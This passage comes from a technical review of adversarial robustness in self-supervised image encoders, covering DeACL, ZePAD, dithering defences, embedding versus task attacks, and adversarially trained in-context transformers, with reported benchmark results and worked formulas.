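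Another option is to train on the self-supervised and labelled tasks together, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with rotation. Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared this with the usual sequence of pretraining first, for eight methods. On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, joint training raised accuracy from 50.9% to 91.0% for colourisation and from 59.2% to 83.4% for MAE. But the sequential version trained only a linear layer on a frozen encoder, so these results don't compare joint training with fine-tuning. In object detection, where the sequential version did fine-tune the detector, the two approaches usually scored within half a point of each other.

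Joint training also did better on noisy CIFAR-10 images, scoring 87.8% with colourisation, against 39.9% for sequential training. The networks had also trained with this noise, so the test doesn't measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack.

Contrastive features sometimes transferred better when frozen. With SimCLR and 10% of the labels from one collection of disaster photographs, the sequential version scored 80.4% on a second collection, compared with 67.7% for joint training. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that frozen features can be safer under distribution shift.

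### Does vulnerability to attack carry over?

Çağatan and colleagues measured how much accuracy eight ResNet-50 encoders lost under attack on ImageNet and on other classification datasets. They then used Spearman correlation to check whether the encoders that lost most on ImageNet also lost most downstream. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Adaptation | Attack | Spearman correlation with ImageNet | Average drop downstream |
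|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Per-image | 0.79 | 60% |
| Linear probe | Universal | 0.83 | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | Per-image | 0.12 | 49% |
| Fine-tuning | Universal | 0.88 | 43% |

With a linear probe, vulnerability measured on ImageNet predicted vulnerability on the new task well. After fine-tuning, it still did so for universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every image, but not for per-image attacks. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes vulnerability to per-image attacks much more than vulnerability to universal ones.

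Eight encoders are too few to establish this firmly. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.64 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.12 and 0.46 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.88, so they overlap.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the most and least accurate of the eight models under attack switched places after fine-tuning. Under FGSM at 0.25/255, SwAV had the lowest accuracy with a frozen encoder (19.4%) and the highest after fine-tuning (79.9%), while the supervised encoder went from the highest (42.8%) to the lowest (62.3%). However, FGSM is a weak attack, and a stronger one could produce a different order.

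The head explains part of the difference. For each model, Çağatan and colleagues divided the average change in the direction of the classifier's output by the average change in the direction of the features:

$$D=\frac{\text{mean}\left(1-\cos(l,\,l_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\text{mean}\left(1-\cos(f,\,f_{\text{adv}})\right)}$$

Here *l* is the class scores and *f* is the features. A high *D* means the head amplifies changes in direction. With linear probes, *D* accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy lost to FGSM, depending on the dataset, but after fine-tuning it accounted for only 5% to 52%. A classifier's robustness therefore depends both on how far an attacker can move the features and on what the head does with them.

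### Making an ordinary encoder robust

AdvCL and DynACL generate attacks throughout pretraining, which would be very expensive for an encoder like DINOv2. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduced a cheaper method, DeACL, that starts with a finished encoder *f* and trains a robust version *f_R*:

$$L=d\left(f_R(x),f(x)\right)+\gamma\,d\left(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}),f_R(x)\right)$$

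The distance *d* is small when two feature vectors point in similar directions. The first term keeps the new encoder's features close to the original ones, so they stay useful. The second makes the features of an attacked image resemble those of the clean image, and *γ* sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term needs labels, and the original encoder can come from any pretraining method.

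Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested whether this protects the tasks for which people use such encoders. They applied DeACL to a DINO transformer using ImageNet photographs, froze the result and trained a linear layer for each task. They then tried two kinds of attack, both with 20 steps of PGD and a bound of 8/255. An embedding attack ignores the task and moves the features as far as possible:

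$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f(x)-f(x+\delta)\rVert_2$$

A task attack instead uses the finished model and raises the loss on the downstream task.

| Task and measure | Encoder | Clean images | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | DINO | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | DINO with DeACL | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| STL-10, accuracy | DINO | 98% | 0% | 0% |
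| STL-10, accuracy | DINO with DeACL | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Pascal VOC segmentation, overlap | DINO | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Pascal VOC segmentation, overlap | DINO with DeACL | 51% | 30% | 2% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | DINO | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | DINO with DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

DINOv2, which Kowalczuk and colleagues tested only without DeACL, also fell to 0% accuracy under task attacks on both classification datasets. DeACL helped a lot against embedding attacks but hardly at all against task attacks, and it slightly reduced performance on clean images in every task. STL-10 was a partial exception, probably because its images come from ImageNet, on which the researchers had tuned the encoder. They suggest DeACL looked stronger in its original tests because those used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, tuning and evaluation.

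Their test was also harsh because they trained DeACL against changes of up to 4/255 and attacked it with changes twice as large. DeACL may protect a task better at the smaller bound, but the larger bound doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of attack, since both used it.

### Why protecting the features doesn't protect the task

Leaving out constant terms, a linear classifier prefers the correct class *y* to a wrong class *j* when (*w_y* − *w_j*) · *f*(*x*) is positive. An attack that shifts the features by Δ reverses this preference if

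$$(w_j-w_y)\cdot\Delta\ >\ (w_y-w_j)\cdot f(x)$$

So the direction of the shift matters as well as its length. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.3 and the two classes differ only in the first of two coordinates, so that *w_j* − *w_y* = (1, 0). An embedding attack finds the shift (0.1, 0.8), which doesn't change the label. A task attack finds (0.4, 0), which is about half as long but does change it. An evaluation that used only embedding attacks would count this image as safe.

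If no permitted change to an image could move its features as far as the nearest decision boundary, every attack would fail, including task attacks. DeACL doesn't guarantee this, because it lowers an average loss over the attacks that PGD finds, and its distance measure doesn't depend on the length of the feature vectors. The classifier is also fitted later, on clean images, so it may give a large weight to a direction in which an attacker can still move the features.

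DeACL could still be useful against an attacker who has the public encoder but doesn't know the task built on it. To stop attackers who know the whole model, Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of attack and perhaps tuning separately for each intended task. Separate tuning would give up much of the convenience of reusing one encoder.

### Newer defences for pretrained encoders

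*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* aims to tune a system once and reuse it for many tasks. Its method, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders pretrained by different methods and then tuned on adversarial examples, and the third learns only from the developer's clean images. Each has its own classifier, whose highest class probability *m* determines its weight in the final decision:

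$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)},\qquad W_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the most confident classifier gets 75% of the weight. In tests, the encoder trained on clean images was usually the most confident on clean inputs, and the tuned encoders were usually more confident on attacked ones.

In the main tests, attacks were built from the public encoder without knowledge of the downstream task, and perturbations were bounded by 10/255. Averaged over eleven encoders, ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 classified 55.0% of attacked traffic signs correctly, compared with 17.2% without a defence, and accuracy on clean signs rose from 79.2% to 83.3%. Tuning on the traffic signs instead raised accuracy under attack to 74.9%, so matching the tuning data to the task still made a large difference.

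Much of the protection may come from the attacker targeting only one of the three encoders. In a test on animal photographs, a single undefended encoder scored 35.5% under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial tuning raised this to 59.4%, and adding the tuning raised it to 74.7%. An attacker who knew about all three encoders could search for changes that mislead them all at once.

A developer can also leave the encoder alone and alter the images. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, and blurs the result. With three levels per colour, a frozen DINOv2 model's accuracy under PGD at 3/255 rose from 0.0% to 89.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Under SIA, an attack designed to survive changes to the image, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 79.6%.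 The processing also helped with image retrieval, and with segmentation and depth estimation, which DeACL had left exposed to task attacks.

These attacks didn't take the defence into account, so Belousov and colleagues tried one that approximates the gradient of the rounding. Accuracy fell only to 77.3%. But the attack apparently didn't account for the blur, which is easy to differentiate exactly. When blur was the only defence, accuracy under the informed attack was still 67.4%, which would be surprising if the attacker had calculated gradients through the blur. An attack that includes every step of the processing could be much more effective.

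### Pretraining against attacks across many tasks

DeACL makes features resistant to attack without using information about the downstream task. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) instead studies transformers trained against attacks on their final predictions across many tasks. They then adapt through in-context learning, in which a transformer uses labelled examples in its input to classify a new input without changing its weights. The examples are clean, and the attacker can alter only the new input.

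Each task in the theory has two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and its inputs have the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The rotation *U* is new for each task, while the mean *μ* and covariance Σ are the same for all of them. If the attacker can change the input by a total length of *ε*√*d*, the best possible classifier in the unrotated coordinates has weights

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

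The number *τ* is zero when there is no attack and grows with the attack's size.

Suppose one feature has mean 2 and variance 4, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.1. Without attacks, the best weights are 0.5 and 2, because the second feature is weak but reliable. If the attacker can make a change of length 0.44, *τ* is 1 and the weights become 0.40 and 0.18. The classifier now relies mainly on the first feature, because such a change can easily reverse the second.

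Kumano proved that an adversarially pretrained transformer can learn to make this adjustment for tasks it has never seen. With *T* pretraining tasks and *N* examples in each, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

A transformer with ordinary pretraining keeps a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in the simplest cases. It learns the weights that are best for clean inputs.

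These guarantees need strong assumptions. They assume that the transformer has a simplified, linear form of attention and enough layers for the complexity of the data, that the attack is shorter than *μ*, and that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano proved that gradual training reaches the optimum only for a two-layer version in which most weights are fixed. Adversarial pretraining can also lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. Robust prediction can need a number of examples proportional to √*d* to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, in settings where one example is enough for ordinary prediction.

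Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. The pretraining tasks had labels, so the experiment doesn't test self-supervised learning. Nobody has yet tried the approach at the scale of an encoder such as DINOv3.
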